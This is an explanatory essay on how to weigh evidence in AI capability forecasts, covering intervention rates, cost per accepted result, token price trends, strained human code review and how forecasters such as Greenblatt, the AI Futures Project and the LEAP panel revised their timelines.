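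METR's finding is also the best argument against giving intervention rates too much weight. If a company can double its pace of progress while people remain in charge, a forecaster who waits for interventions to disappear will notice the effects of AI far too late. This argument applies to forecasts about the speed of research or the output of a firm, where an agent that needs help twice a day may be enormously useful, but not to forecasts that AI will do something alone. People who make forecasts about AI working alone often cite evidence that supports only forecasts about speed or output.

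### How a change in the work can hide progress

As agents improve, people give them harder tasks, which need more help. The average number of interventions can then rise even though the agent needs less help with every type of task. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

| | Short tasks | Interventions per short task | Long tasks | Interventions per long task | Average per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
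| First year | 900 | 0.2 | 100 | 5 | 0.68 |
| Second year | 600 | 0.1 | 400 | 3 | 1.26 |

The rate fell by half on short tasks and by 40% on long ones, yet the overall average almost doubled. The remedy is to apply the second year's rates to the first year's mix of tasks:

(900 × 0.1 + 100 × 3) / 1,000 = 0.39

With the mix held fixed, the average fell from 0.68 to 0.39, or by 43%.

Counting interventions per hour of equivalent human work also helps. If a short task would take a person half an hour and a long one eight hours, the rate falls from 0.54 to 0.36 interventions per hour. This drop correctly shows an improvement but understates it, because long tasks in this example need more help per hour as well as per task.

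The same effect can make an agent seem to improve when it hasn't. If the rates for short and long tasks had stayed at their first-year levels, but the firm had given the agent 950 short tasks and 50 long ones, the average would have fallen from 0.68 to 0.44.

The mix of real work can change substantially within six months. Anthropic found that the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026. The share spent operating software rose from 14% to 21%, and the share spent on writing and data analysis roughly doubled to 20%. Judging by what freelancers would charge, the average task became 27% more valuable. Average intervention rates from the start and end of that period therefore cover different mixes of work.

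### Trust, inattention and skill

Even when the tasks stay the same, the intervention rate may fall because people trust the agent more and let it continue past a point where they would once have stopped it. If the results are just as good, the earlier interventions were unnecessary. The decline then reflects an ability the agent already had, so a forecaster should not extrapolate it as a trend in capability.

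A log of takeovers doesn't distinguish miles on which a self-driving car needed no help from miles on which nobody was watching, so inattention doesn't show up until something goes wrong. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone.

Testers can estimate how much supervisors miss by planting errors. Suppose that in the first year a bookkeeper corrects 12 of the agent's own errors in 100 sets of accounts, and catches 60% of the errors that a tester has secretly planted. The agent probably made about 12/0.6 = 20 errors. The next year the bookkeeper corrects only eight, but also catches only 30% of the planted ones, which suggests about 27. Corrections fell by a third while errors rose by a third. (These numbers are invented, and the method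 assumes that planted errors are as easy to spot as real ones.)

Users' skill also matters. In Anthropic's data, each instruction from a novice led to about five actions, compared with about 12 for an expert. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Someone who gives up early may have made very few corrections, so a study that leaves out abandoned tasks could make the agent look most independent with the users it helped least.

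For a falling rate to show growing ability, a tester has to hold these things fixed:

- the tasks, or at least the weight that each type of task has in the average
- the people, their skill and their instructions about when to step in
- how closely they watch, with planted errors or a full review afterwards as a check
- the harness, including which actions need approval and what automatic monitors do
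- the definition of an intervention
- the standard that finished work must meet, with failed and abandoned tasks left in the count

Companies rarely keep all of this constant in daily use, but they could in an experiment. A firm could give the same 200 tasks to last year's model and this year's, in the same harness, and randomly assign the runs to supervisors who do not know which model they are watching. If the newer model needs fewer corrections and the accepted work is equally good, the model is almost certainly the reason. Because developers often stop selling old models, the firm would have to plan ahead or ask the developer for access.

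### What a record without interventions proves

If an agent completes 100 tasks and a careful supervisor never has to step in, the agent may still need help on about 3% of tasks. An agent with that rate would have about a 5% chance of completing all 100 without help (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). By the same 5% standard, the highest rate compatible with *n* tasks without an intervention is about 3/*n*. Showing that an agent needs help less than once in 1,000 tasks therefore takes about 3,000 tasks in a row without an intervention.

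Whether 3% is good enough depends on what happens when nobody is there to step in. A bookkeeper who reviews every set of accounts anyway can accept 3%, though the price of that review belongs in the full cost of the result. For driving, the same approximation means that a fleet would need to cover about 240 million miles without a death to show, on that evidence alone, that it was safer than American drivers. No test with a safety driver has come close to that distance, so companies have had to rely on rates of less serious crashes, which are frequent enough to measure.

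## Working out the full cost of a result

If an AI agent prepares a client's accounts and a bookkeeper reviews every set, the client pays for both the agent and the review. The client also pays for attempts that fail the review, for repairs, and later for any mistakes the bookkeeper missed. A capability claim should include these costs, because people often confuse forecasts of what AI can do with forecasts of how widely it will be used. A success that took thousands of attempts can show that AI can do a task, but it is poor evidence that many people will soon use AI for it, since few of them would pay for that many attempts.

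### Cost per accepted result

The cost per accepted result is all spending on attempts, checking and repair, divided by the number of results that pass the check. Suppose each attempt costs *c* in computing and *k* in checking, and a share *p* of attempts pass. Then:

cost per accepted result = (*c* + *k*) / *p* + *r* + *e* × *L*

Here *r* is the average spending on repairs per accepted result. The last term adds the damage from errors that the check missed, where *e* is the share of accepted results that contain such an error and *L* is the average loss it causes.

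Suppose an agent uses $5 of computing per set of accounts, each set costs $40 to check, and the agent succeeds 50% of the time. (All figures about accounts in this section are invented.) Before counting repairs and missed errors, each accepted set costs $45/0.5 = $90.

| Change to the example | Cost per accepted result |
|---|---|
| None | $90 |
| Computing becomes ten times cheaper | $81 |
| Checking takes half as long | $50 |
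| Success rate rises to 90% | $50 |
| $10 of repairs, and a $500 loss from 2% of accepted sets | $110 |

Making computing ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by only a tenth, because most of the money goes on the bookkeeper's time. A better success rate saves much more, because the client pays for less time spent reading bad work.

The $90 is also the break-even point for a firm that never retries. Many agents fail the same tasks every time, so a firm might try the agent once and give the failures to a bookkeeper who charges *H* per set. The average set then costs $45 + 0.5*H*, which is less than *H* whenever the bookkeeper charges more than $90.

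### What the Erdős test cost

Announcements of AI results often give only the price of the successful attempt. Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, called one outcome "a fantastic result for $2,000", but added that the price should include failed attempts and some of the cost of developing the model. Every estimate should include the failed attempts, but a buyer pays for development only through the price of the model.

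Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of five AI models on open Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom chose 68 problems that he considered important and difficult. Each model got one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 of computing and 72 hours. The models worked without human help or internet access, and a solution counted only if it was a Lean proof or disproof that passed an automatic check.

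GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. At the limit of $300 each, 68 attempts cost about $20,000, so Adamczewski and Bloom estimate the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000, about 40 times the cost of either successful attempt. This estimate is rough because it is based on only two successes. The true success rate at that limit could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 10%, which would mean a cost of about $3,000 to $80,000 per solution.

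Epoch AI also made further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the problems:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The cheapest successful attempts at each solved problem cost $1,586 in total. The full bill was more than $220,000, or at least $44,000 per solved problem, because it included 172 unsuccessful attempts at 56 other problems. Astra could solve problem 74 every time for less than $300, but nobody knew that beforehand, and most of the money was spent finding out which problems it could solve.

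Five solved problems are good evidence for a forecast that AI can settle important open problems on its own, but they do not give a success rate, because Epoch AI tried some problems more often than others and changed the set-up along the way. The rate of two in 68 is a better guide to what $300 will buy on a problem of this kind.

A pricing mistake gave Astra a larger budget than Epoch AI intended. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. Attempts meant to stop at $300 could therefore run until they had cost $545 to $572. Astra disproved problem 1 for $405, but Epoch AI left that out of the score because it exceeded $300. Counting it, the run produced three solutions for about $37,000, or roughly $12,000 each. With nearly double the intended limit, Astra found one more solution and the average cost per solution rose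 only a little, but one extra success is weak evidence of a trend.

Using Lean keeps the $40 checking problem out of these figures, but it means the model must also formalise its proof. An OpenAI model's written proof about the unit distance problem was 18 pages long, and a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. A model might therefore find the right argument but use up its budget while formalising it, so $10,000 could overstate the cost of finding a proof. That figure also leaves out the time mathematicians will spend understanding the solutions.

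According to Epoch AI's page for the benchmark, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them from OpenAI's October release. This should substantially raise a forecast of what AI can solve, but it should hardly change a forecast of what a solution costs, because OpenAI has not published its spending on the thousands of problems that the release does not cover.

### Prices of tokens, scores and tasks

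Developers charge by the token, a short piece of text. The computing cost of an attempt is the price per token times the number of tokens the agent uses, so it can rise even as the price per token falls. If the price halves and a new model uses six times as many tokens, each attempt costs three times as much. Studies of AI prices reach very different conclusions partly because some measure the price per token and others measure the cost of completing a task.

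According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), the median list price fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026. But the median depends on which models are on sale, and input prices in the study range from $0.01 to $150 per million tokens.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tried to hold quality constant. The simplest method follows each model's own price from month to month, and it shows a fall of only 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Developers rarely cut the price of an existing model. They release a better one at a similar price, and this method misses the improvement. Zhu therefore estimated each model's capability from its benchmark scores and fitted a regression:

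log(price) = α + β × capability + month effect

The month effect shows how the price of a given level of capability changed over time. That price fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The whole decline came in 2025, and the price did not fall between January and July 2026. The estimate also depends on which benchmarks are included. Six of the ten that link older models to newer ones show signs of leaked answers. Without those six, the estimated decline is 29% a year, and the interval includes zero.

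Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest price on offer, and compared the models that gave the best scores for the money. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. The evidence on programming is thin, with 21 price points for SWE-bench Verified.

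Over the same period, the cost of running the best models on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* explains how both trends can hold. Models do better with more spending on reasoning, so the best scores get more expensive, while any score a model has already reached soon gets cheaper. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues associate about half of the measured progress with higher spending.

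Zhu could not tell whether the price of a completed task had gone up or down. Three versions of the index gave a fall of 38% a year and rises of 36% and 120%, and each was compatible with no change. Zhu had only one measurement of tokens per task, from summer 2026, and had to apply it to earlier months. The first version of the paper reported that the price per task had fallen, but Zhu has withdrawn that claim.

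| What the buyer gets | Change in price per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A token from the same model | Down 7% | Zhu |
| A token at the same capability | Down about 40% | Zhu |
| The same benchmark score | Down 80% to 90% | Gundlach and colleagues |
| The best model's run of a benchmark | Up 3 to 18 times | Gundlach and colleagues |
| A completed task | Unknown | Zhu |

The second and third rows still disagree by a lot. Gundlach and colleagues followed the best bargains, while Zhu averaged over the whole market. This explains at most part of the gap, because even when Zhu looked only at the cheapest sufficiently capable model, the price fell by just 37% to 57% a year, depending on the level of capability. The dates probably matter too, because Zhu's data include the flat months of 2026. Emberson and Roodman at Epoch AI, whom Zhu cites, estimate that the cost of reaching a given performance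 has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. A forecaster estimating when today's best result will become cheap should start from the faster estimates, but allow for a much slower fall.

### What agents cost per hour of human work

Benchmark questions are short, but forecasts are often about long jobs. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Toby Ord calculated how much agents cost for each hour of human work they replace. He took a METR chart of time horizon against spending and divided the cost of a task by the time a person would need for it. For comparison, METR's software engineers cost about $120 an hour.

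Each agent has a task length at which this hourly cost is lowest. The lowest cost was about $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $40 for o3. Tasks longer than this cost more per hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its 50% horizon of an hour and a half. An agent fails half of the tasks at its 50% horizon, so the $120 and $350 figures double to $240 and $700 per hour of successful work, not including the cost of checking it.

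Ord concluded that the horizon trend partly reflects growing spending, and that practical use would lag increasingly behind the trend. He called the evidence moderate. It came from one chart of a few models, and METR had only estimated OpenAI's prices, so the true costs of GPT-5 and o3 might have been several times lower than estimated.

In a reply, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reached the opposite conclusion. It found that the cost of running each new frontier model on tasks at its 50% horizon had not risen relative to human pay. When it counted only runs that cost at most 1/32 of what a person would, the horizon still doubled about every three months. At Ord's rate of $120 an hour for human work, that limit is $3.75 for a task that takes a person an hour.

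The spending limit tests Ord's claim directly, because a trend that depended on high spending should have slowed sharply under the limit. Redwood's result is therefore the better guide for software tasks with automatic scoring, and affordable agents probably follow the best ones closely. Neither analysis includes human checking, because METR's tasks need very little of it, but in the accounts example checking makes up $80 of the $90 cost.

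### Where review and release absorb the gain

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records from a mid-sized software company to show what happens when agents produce more work than people can check. The study followed 802 developers whose technology chief had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The chief measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting them.

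Developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Not all of this increase came from AI. The researchers' main estimate of the gain from AI, based on comparing developers with colleagues in the same months, is 46%. They warn that the exact size is uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use the tools.

Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer a month between July 2025 and April 2026. By April 2026 it was about $19 per pull request, more than ten times the July 2025 figure, even though tokens of a given quality had become cheaper. That is still small compared with wages. A developer who costs $12,000 a month (an invented figure) and produces 21 pull requests in that time costs about $570 per pull request.

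Human review did not keep pace with the growth in code. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that got a review with written comments fell from 39% to 21%. Because there were more pull requests and a smaller share got human review, the number that no human reviewed grew roughly ninefold.

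In the formula, the company held down *k* by checking less, which may have raised *e*. There is little sign of that so far. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and fixes soon after a change did not become unusually common. These measures are coarse, as He and colleagues say, and they miss problems that take months to appear. The stable figures suggest that some of the dropped review was unnecessary, but a forecaster should not yet assume that all of it was.

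The same trend appears in the public code of AI developers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds that about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use had a human reviewer. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, though this gap disappears after weighting by contributor. Among contributors the study classes as operators of agent fleets, the rate fell below 30%. That group's rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so agents account for at most part of the difference between this group and other contributors.

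More accepted code also doesn't necessarily mean more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Autonomous agents, together with the earlier tools, raised the number of saved code changes by 180%. According to LeadDev, lines of code rose by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by only 20%, though MIT Sloan's September account of the research puts the rise in releases at 30%. Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps on four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

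They explain the shrinking gain by the human work that remains between writing code and releasing it. Their estimate of the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily AI can replace human effort, is 0.25, where zero would mean that it cannot replace any. A standard formula shows how severe that limit is. With AI work *A* and human work *H* measured relative to their starting levels, and an assumed equal weight on each:

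output = ( ½ *A*⁻³ + ½ *H*⁻³ )^(−1/3)

If *A* rises by 180% and *H* stays the same, output rises by 24%. If *A* grows without limit, output rises by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption, so the match with the reported 20% or 30% is partly luck. But with an elasticity this low, human work would limit output even if code were free and unlimited.

### Whether falling prices make today's cost irrelevant

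Some forecasters would ignore high costs altogether because AI prices have fallen so quickly. On ARC-AGI-1, for example, Gundlach and colleagues note that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per puzzle to run o3 at its highest setting in 2024. Within about two years, Gemini 3.1 Pro got a higher score for $0.52 per puzzle, nearly 6,000 times cheaper, so it would have been a mistake to dismiss the o3 result as too expensive to matter.

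How long a forecaster should expect to wait depends on the gap between today's cost *C* and an affordable cost *B*, and on the factor *f* by which prices fall each year:

years to wait = log(*C* / *B*) / log(*f*)

A result that costs 100 times too much becomes affordable in two years if prices fall tenfold a year, and in just under three years if they fall fivefold. If prices fall at Zhu's rate of 40% a year, it takes nine years. A hundredfold gap therefore matters little to a forecast about 2032 if the faster estimates hold, but it nearly settles a forecast about next year. Zhu warns that the fitted rate doesn't support forecasts of later prices, so it makes sense to try several rates.

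The formula applies to computing alone. Suppose the accounts agent needed $5,000 of computing per attempt instead of $5, with the same $40 of checking and 50% success rate:

| Years from now | Cost if computing falls 40% a year | Cost if it falls fivefold | Cost if it falls tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,080 | $10,080 | $10,080 |
| 1 | $6,080 | $2,080 | $1,080 |
| 2 | $3,680 | $480 | $180 |
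| 3 | $2,240 | $160 | $90 |
| 4 | $1,376 | $96 | $81 |

In the first year or two, cheaper computing lowers the cost a lot. After that the cost approaches $80, which is the $40 of checking divided by the success rate, and cheaper computing can't bring it any lower. If a bookkeeper charges $70, then even with free computing, the agent would be worth using only if its success rate rose above 57%.

The argument for ignoring cost is strongest for work that a program can check, such as formal proofs, and for work where computing makes up most of the bill, which may include OpenAI's research, given how heavily its researchers use agents. The argument also applies only to results that AI has already achieved. A forecast about the hardest work the newest model can do has to allow for the possibility that the best results will continue to get more expensive.

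The floor set by human checking can fall too. A client has reason to check only while the expected loss from bad work exceeds the price of the check. Ignoring the cost of redoing failed work, checking stops being worthwhile when:

failure rate < *k* / *L*

If checking a set of accounts costs $40 and a bad set costs the client $200, the client can stop checking once the agent fails less than 20% of the time. If a bad set could lead to a $20,000 tax penalty, the failure rate would have to be below 0.2%, and the client would need thousands of checked results to be confident of that. Falling prices could bring agents into cheap work where mistakes cost little within a year or two of the first success, while work with expensive mistakes stays limited by how fast people can check it.

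## Revising the forecast when the evidence is in

A forecaster may have several findings about the same agent, such as a trial on new companies, a count of corrections and a cost per accepted result. Each finding has a likelihood ratio, and multiplying the ratios gives their combined effect on the odds. But if the forecaster calculates each ratio without accounting for the findings already included, some of the evidence will be counted twice.

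### Combining findings that share a cause

Suppose the accounts forecast stands at 20% and five findings arrive during 2027. (The ratios are invented.)

| Finding | Ratio taken alone | Ratio given the findings above it |
|---|---|---|
| One developer shows its agent finishing a large company's accounts | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| A rival's new agent does well in an outside trial on new companies | 2 | 2 |
| The rival's agent also does well at payroll | 2 | 1.4 |
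| Its users correct it less often than they corrected the previous version | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Its cost per accepted set of accounts falls | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| **All five multiplied** | 8.6 | 4.4 |
| **The 20% forecast becomes** | 68% | 53% |

The last three findings come from the same model and developer as the second, so the forecaster should half expect them after seeing it. Suppose the payroll result had a 60% chance if the forecast is true and 30% if it is false, which is a ratio of 2. An agent that did well in the trial is likely to do well at payroll too, whether or not the forecast is true. Knowing the trial result might raise the two chances to 84% and 60%, and their ratio is only 1.4. In general, for findings A and B:

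combined ratio = P(A if true) / P(A if false) × P(B if true, given A) / P(B if false, given A)

If the trial result made the payroll result certain, the second fraction would be 1 and the payroll test would add nothing. Dependence can also make evidence stronger, as when a re-test rules out an artefact that could have explained the original result.

Few people can estimate five conditional probabilities with any confidence. It is easier to group all the findings about one system and ask how likely the whole group would be if the forecast were false.

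News coverage makes double counting easy. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* and a largely identical article in ETV Bharat all covered METR's November report on Anthropic, so together they count as one piece of evidence.

The report's findings also overlap. Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on the company's own benchmark index (95% interval, 1.5 to 2.8), The Indian Express reports. Staff using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. Both figures come from one company and describe the same models. According to Infobae, METR treated the staff polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up one employee doesn't speed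 up the whole company equally. Once a forecaster has counted the benchmark figure, the polls should barely change the forecast.

### How much a failure should count

A failure is strong evidence against a forecast only if the system would probably have passed had the forecast been true. The table compares a failure on the accounts test described earlier with two less informative failures. All three examples are invented.

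| What failed | Chance of failure if true | Chance of failure if false | Likelihood ratio | A 20% forecast becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The accounts test, properly set up | 10% | 70% | 0.14 | 3% |
| The same test, with a 40% chance that a broken harness would have failed any agent | 46% | 82% | 0.56 | 12% |
| A much harder test that nobody expected an agent to pass yet | 95% | 98% | 0.97 | 19.5% |

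Harness problems are common on long tasks. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes trying to automate safety research with Claude Opus 4.5, which kept skipping large parts of the work. He got around much of this with better prompts and software that managed several agents. Later, with that set-up, agents did what he judged to be 3 to 12 months of useful human work on big programming projects. Someone who had stopped at the first harness would have blamed the model for the failure. But Greenblatt believes most of the remaining failures on METR's tasks reflect real limits of the models.

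Low scores also go out of date quickly. Suppose an agent solves 2% of a test's tasks and its odds of success double every four months. Its score will rise to 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40% and 57% over two years. The agent looks hopeless for most of the first year, although its odds are improving at the same rate throughout.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, admits he had not appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can be as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. In 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 62.7% in six months. If AI fails a test in early 2027, a forecaster therefore can't infer much about how it will do at the end of 2028 without knowing how fast scores are rising.

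### Greenblatt's two revisions

Greenblatt has published enough numbers for readers to work out the likelihood ratios behind his revisions. He forecasts that AI will fully automate AI research and development. The start of 2029 and the end of 2028 are the same deadline.

| Revision | Deadline | Before | After | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After GPT-5, 2025 | Start of 2029 | 25% | 15% | 0.53 |
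| After GPT-5, 2025 | Start of 2033 | 50% | 45% | 0.82 |
| Spring 2026 | End of 2028 | 15% | about 26% | 2.0 |

The probability of meeting the near deadline fell more in 2025 because it depended on a big jump in agents' abilities, which didn't come. Greenblatt saw some evidence for a higher probability by 2033, since a steady and fairly fast trend made it less likely that progress would soon level off.

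A reader asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into one model, since OpenAI might have been aiming for a cheap product rather than the most impressive one. Greenblatt's stated case rested on the whole year's trend, not just GPT-5, but his prediction from that trend proved too slow. He expected time horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years, while the recent doubling time is about 110 days (3.6 months).

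By spring 2026, several models in a row had beaten his expectations. He wrote that one such surprise should change a forecast only a little, since some models will be larger jumps than others, but Claude Opus 4.6 surprised him after he had already adjusted for Opus 4.5. He had also seen agents complete software projects that would take people months or years, when the results were easy and cheap to check. He raised his estimate of the 50% time horizon on such work from about four times the horizon on METR's tasks to about 20 times.

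In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt only doubled the odds despite an error that large, because most AI research is not easy and cheap to check, and he found that agents' judgement was improving much more slowly than their ability to work through a well-specified job. More useful AI also speeds up AI research, which brings full automation closer, but his earlier forecast already assumed that this would happen as AI improved, so he didn't count the speed-up again as a separate reason for a shorter timeline.

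The two revisions almost cancel, since 0.53 × 2.0 is about 1.05. That alone doesn't make either of them a mistake, because a consistent forecaster can't predict the direction of the next revision, and some will reverse earlier ones. But Greenblatt says that his numbers are unstable and that he moved a moderate amount within a single week just from thinking more, so a gap of a few points between two of his forecasts is best treated as noise.

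### New evidence and new models at the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, regularly publishes revised forecasts. In early 2026, the main milestone it was forecasting was the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's by a similar amount.

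The model behind those dates used METR's time horizons, which the group thought were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. New measurements can change the estimated doubling time, but the model also needs an estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would have, which no measurement supplies. If a forecaster decides that an Automated Coder needs a horizon four times longer, the forecast date becomes about eight months later without any new evidence.

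Partly for this reason, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other methods in August. The one they prefer uses uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. They assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂( (uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1) )

Kokotajlo thought an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Applying the formula to three starting points that the update mentions gives very different dates:

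| Uplift now | Doubling time | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, Kokotajlo's median | 5 months | 21 months from August 2026 | May 2028 |
| 1.04, roughly his lower bound | 5 months | 44 months from August 2026 | April 2030 |
| 4, from a survey of Anthropic staff | 3.6 months | 10 months from April 2026 | Early 2027 |

The group's medians hardly moved in August, so this was mainly a change of model. Kokotajlo was somewhat more confident because the methods based on time horizon, uplift and revenue gave nearly the same date. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs to all three and because uplift and revenue rise together when a company releases a better model. The update concedes that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their views, although they tried not to look at the results first.

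The November revision was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. April's "mid-2028" forecast was for the Automated Coder, a less demanding milestone, so comparing it directly with November's "2027" understates how far the group has moved.

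METR's report was the biggest single cause of the revision. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, based on the doubled pace at Anthropic and METR's guess that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Even in Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of the group's, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. A result that a forecaster thought so unlikely can justify a large revision.

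The forecasters used several methods to work out how large the revision should be. In one, they ran their model many times with different assumptions and kept only the runs with a speed-up of about 1.7 in November 2026. The median arrival date in those runs was February 2027. Runs that also had a speed-up of 1.2 in May gave later dates, because they were accelerating more slowly. Simpler extrapolations mostly pointed to the second half of 2027, and one based on staff's reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028.

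Keeping only the runs that match the result is a sound way to apply Bayes' rule if the model is right. But a model that gave that result less than a 4% chance may be wrong in a way that none of its runs captures. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault and reached no strong conclusion. Several of their methods use Anthropic's data, so the results are not independent confirmations of the 2027 forecast.

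METR's uncertainty matters even more. At the bottom of its range of 1.3 to 3, with 80% due to AI, the AI speed-up is 1.24, which is within the 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected this year, according to Zvi. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. A forecaster should average over the whole range rather than treat 1.7 as a measurement. This makes the revision smaller but still substantial, because most of the range lies above what these forecasters had expected.

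### Panels that expected slower progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel changed its near-term expectations too slowly. Todd, who is on the panel, compares some of its forecasts with what happened:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | 14% in 2026 (median expert) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
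| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that people do with AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Most of the panel's members were right, however, that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

These four misses have a common cause, so a forecaster should correct for them once rather than treat them as separate reasons to expect faster progress. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the previous year's faster trend would last, and many of his forecasts assumed something halfway between the fast and slow trends. The fast trend continued, which should raise forecasts for all digital work with checkable results. The misses are much weaker evidence about the wider economy, since the GDP and jobs forecasts held up.

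In the institute's June 2026 report on AGI timelines, the median panel member gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. Someone who gives an 80% chance of arrival by 2100, and an even chance of arrival by 2050 if it arrives by then, is giving a 40% chance by 2050, so a newspaper reporting that "experts expect AGI by 2050" would overstate the forecast. The institute also set a demanding standard, requiring AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

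On Metaculus, the median dates for general AI moved later between 2025 and July 2026, even as AI beat most benchmark forecasts. In July the medians were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system.

Part of such a shift can come from time passing without the event. Suppose a forecaster is certain that an event will happen in 2026–2031 and thinks each of the six years is equally likely. The median is the end of 2028. If 2026 passes without the event, five years remain and the median moves six months later, to the middle of 2029, even though nothing surprising has happened. Only a shift larger than the one expected from the passage of time is a sign that forecasters have become more pessimistic. The July figures also came before GPT-6 Astra and METR's report, so they can't reflect forecasters' reactions to either.

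### Witkin and METR on the time-horizon trend

Many of these revisions rely on METR's time horizon, which Nathan Witkin thinks should not change anyone's forecast. He objects that the tasks were contrived and the sample of people was small and biased. METR also paid those people by the hour, so slow work paid better, and gave a speed bonus only to the fastest person on each task. When METR compared some of these people with engineers who maintained the code in question, the maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster. Witkin also estimates that about a third of the main group of tasks have public solutions, which models may have seen in training.

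The usual reply is that errors like these change the level of the line but not its slope. If every task really takes an expert a tenth of the time METR assigns it, every horizon is ten times too long, but the doubling time is the same.

Witkin answers that the errors are uneven, since experts may save little time on a one-minute task and a lot on a ten-hour one. Suppose experts are no faster on one-minute tasks and ten times faster on ten-hour tasks, with the gap growing steadily in between on a logarithmic scale. An increase from one minute to 600 by METR's measure would then be an increase from one minute to 60 in expert time. Each METR doubling would be worth log(60)/log(600), or 0.64, of an expert doubling, so a doubling time of seven months would become 11 months.

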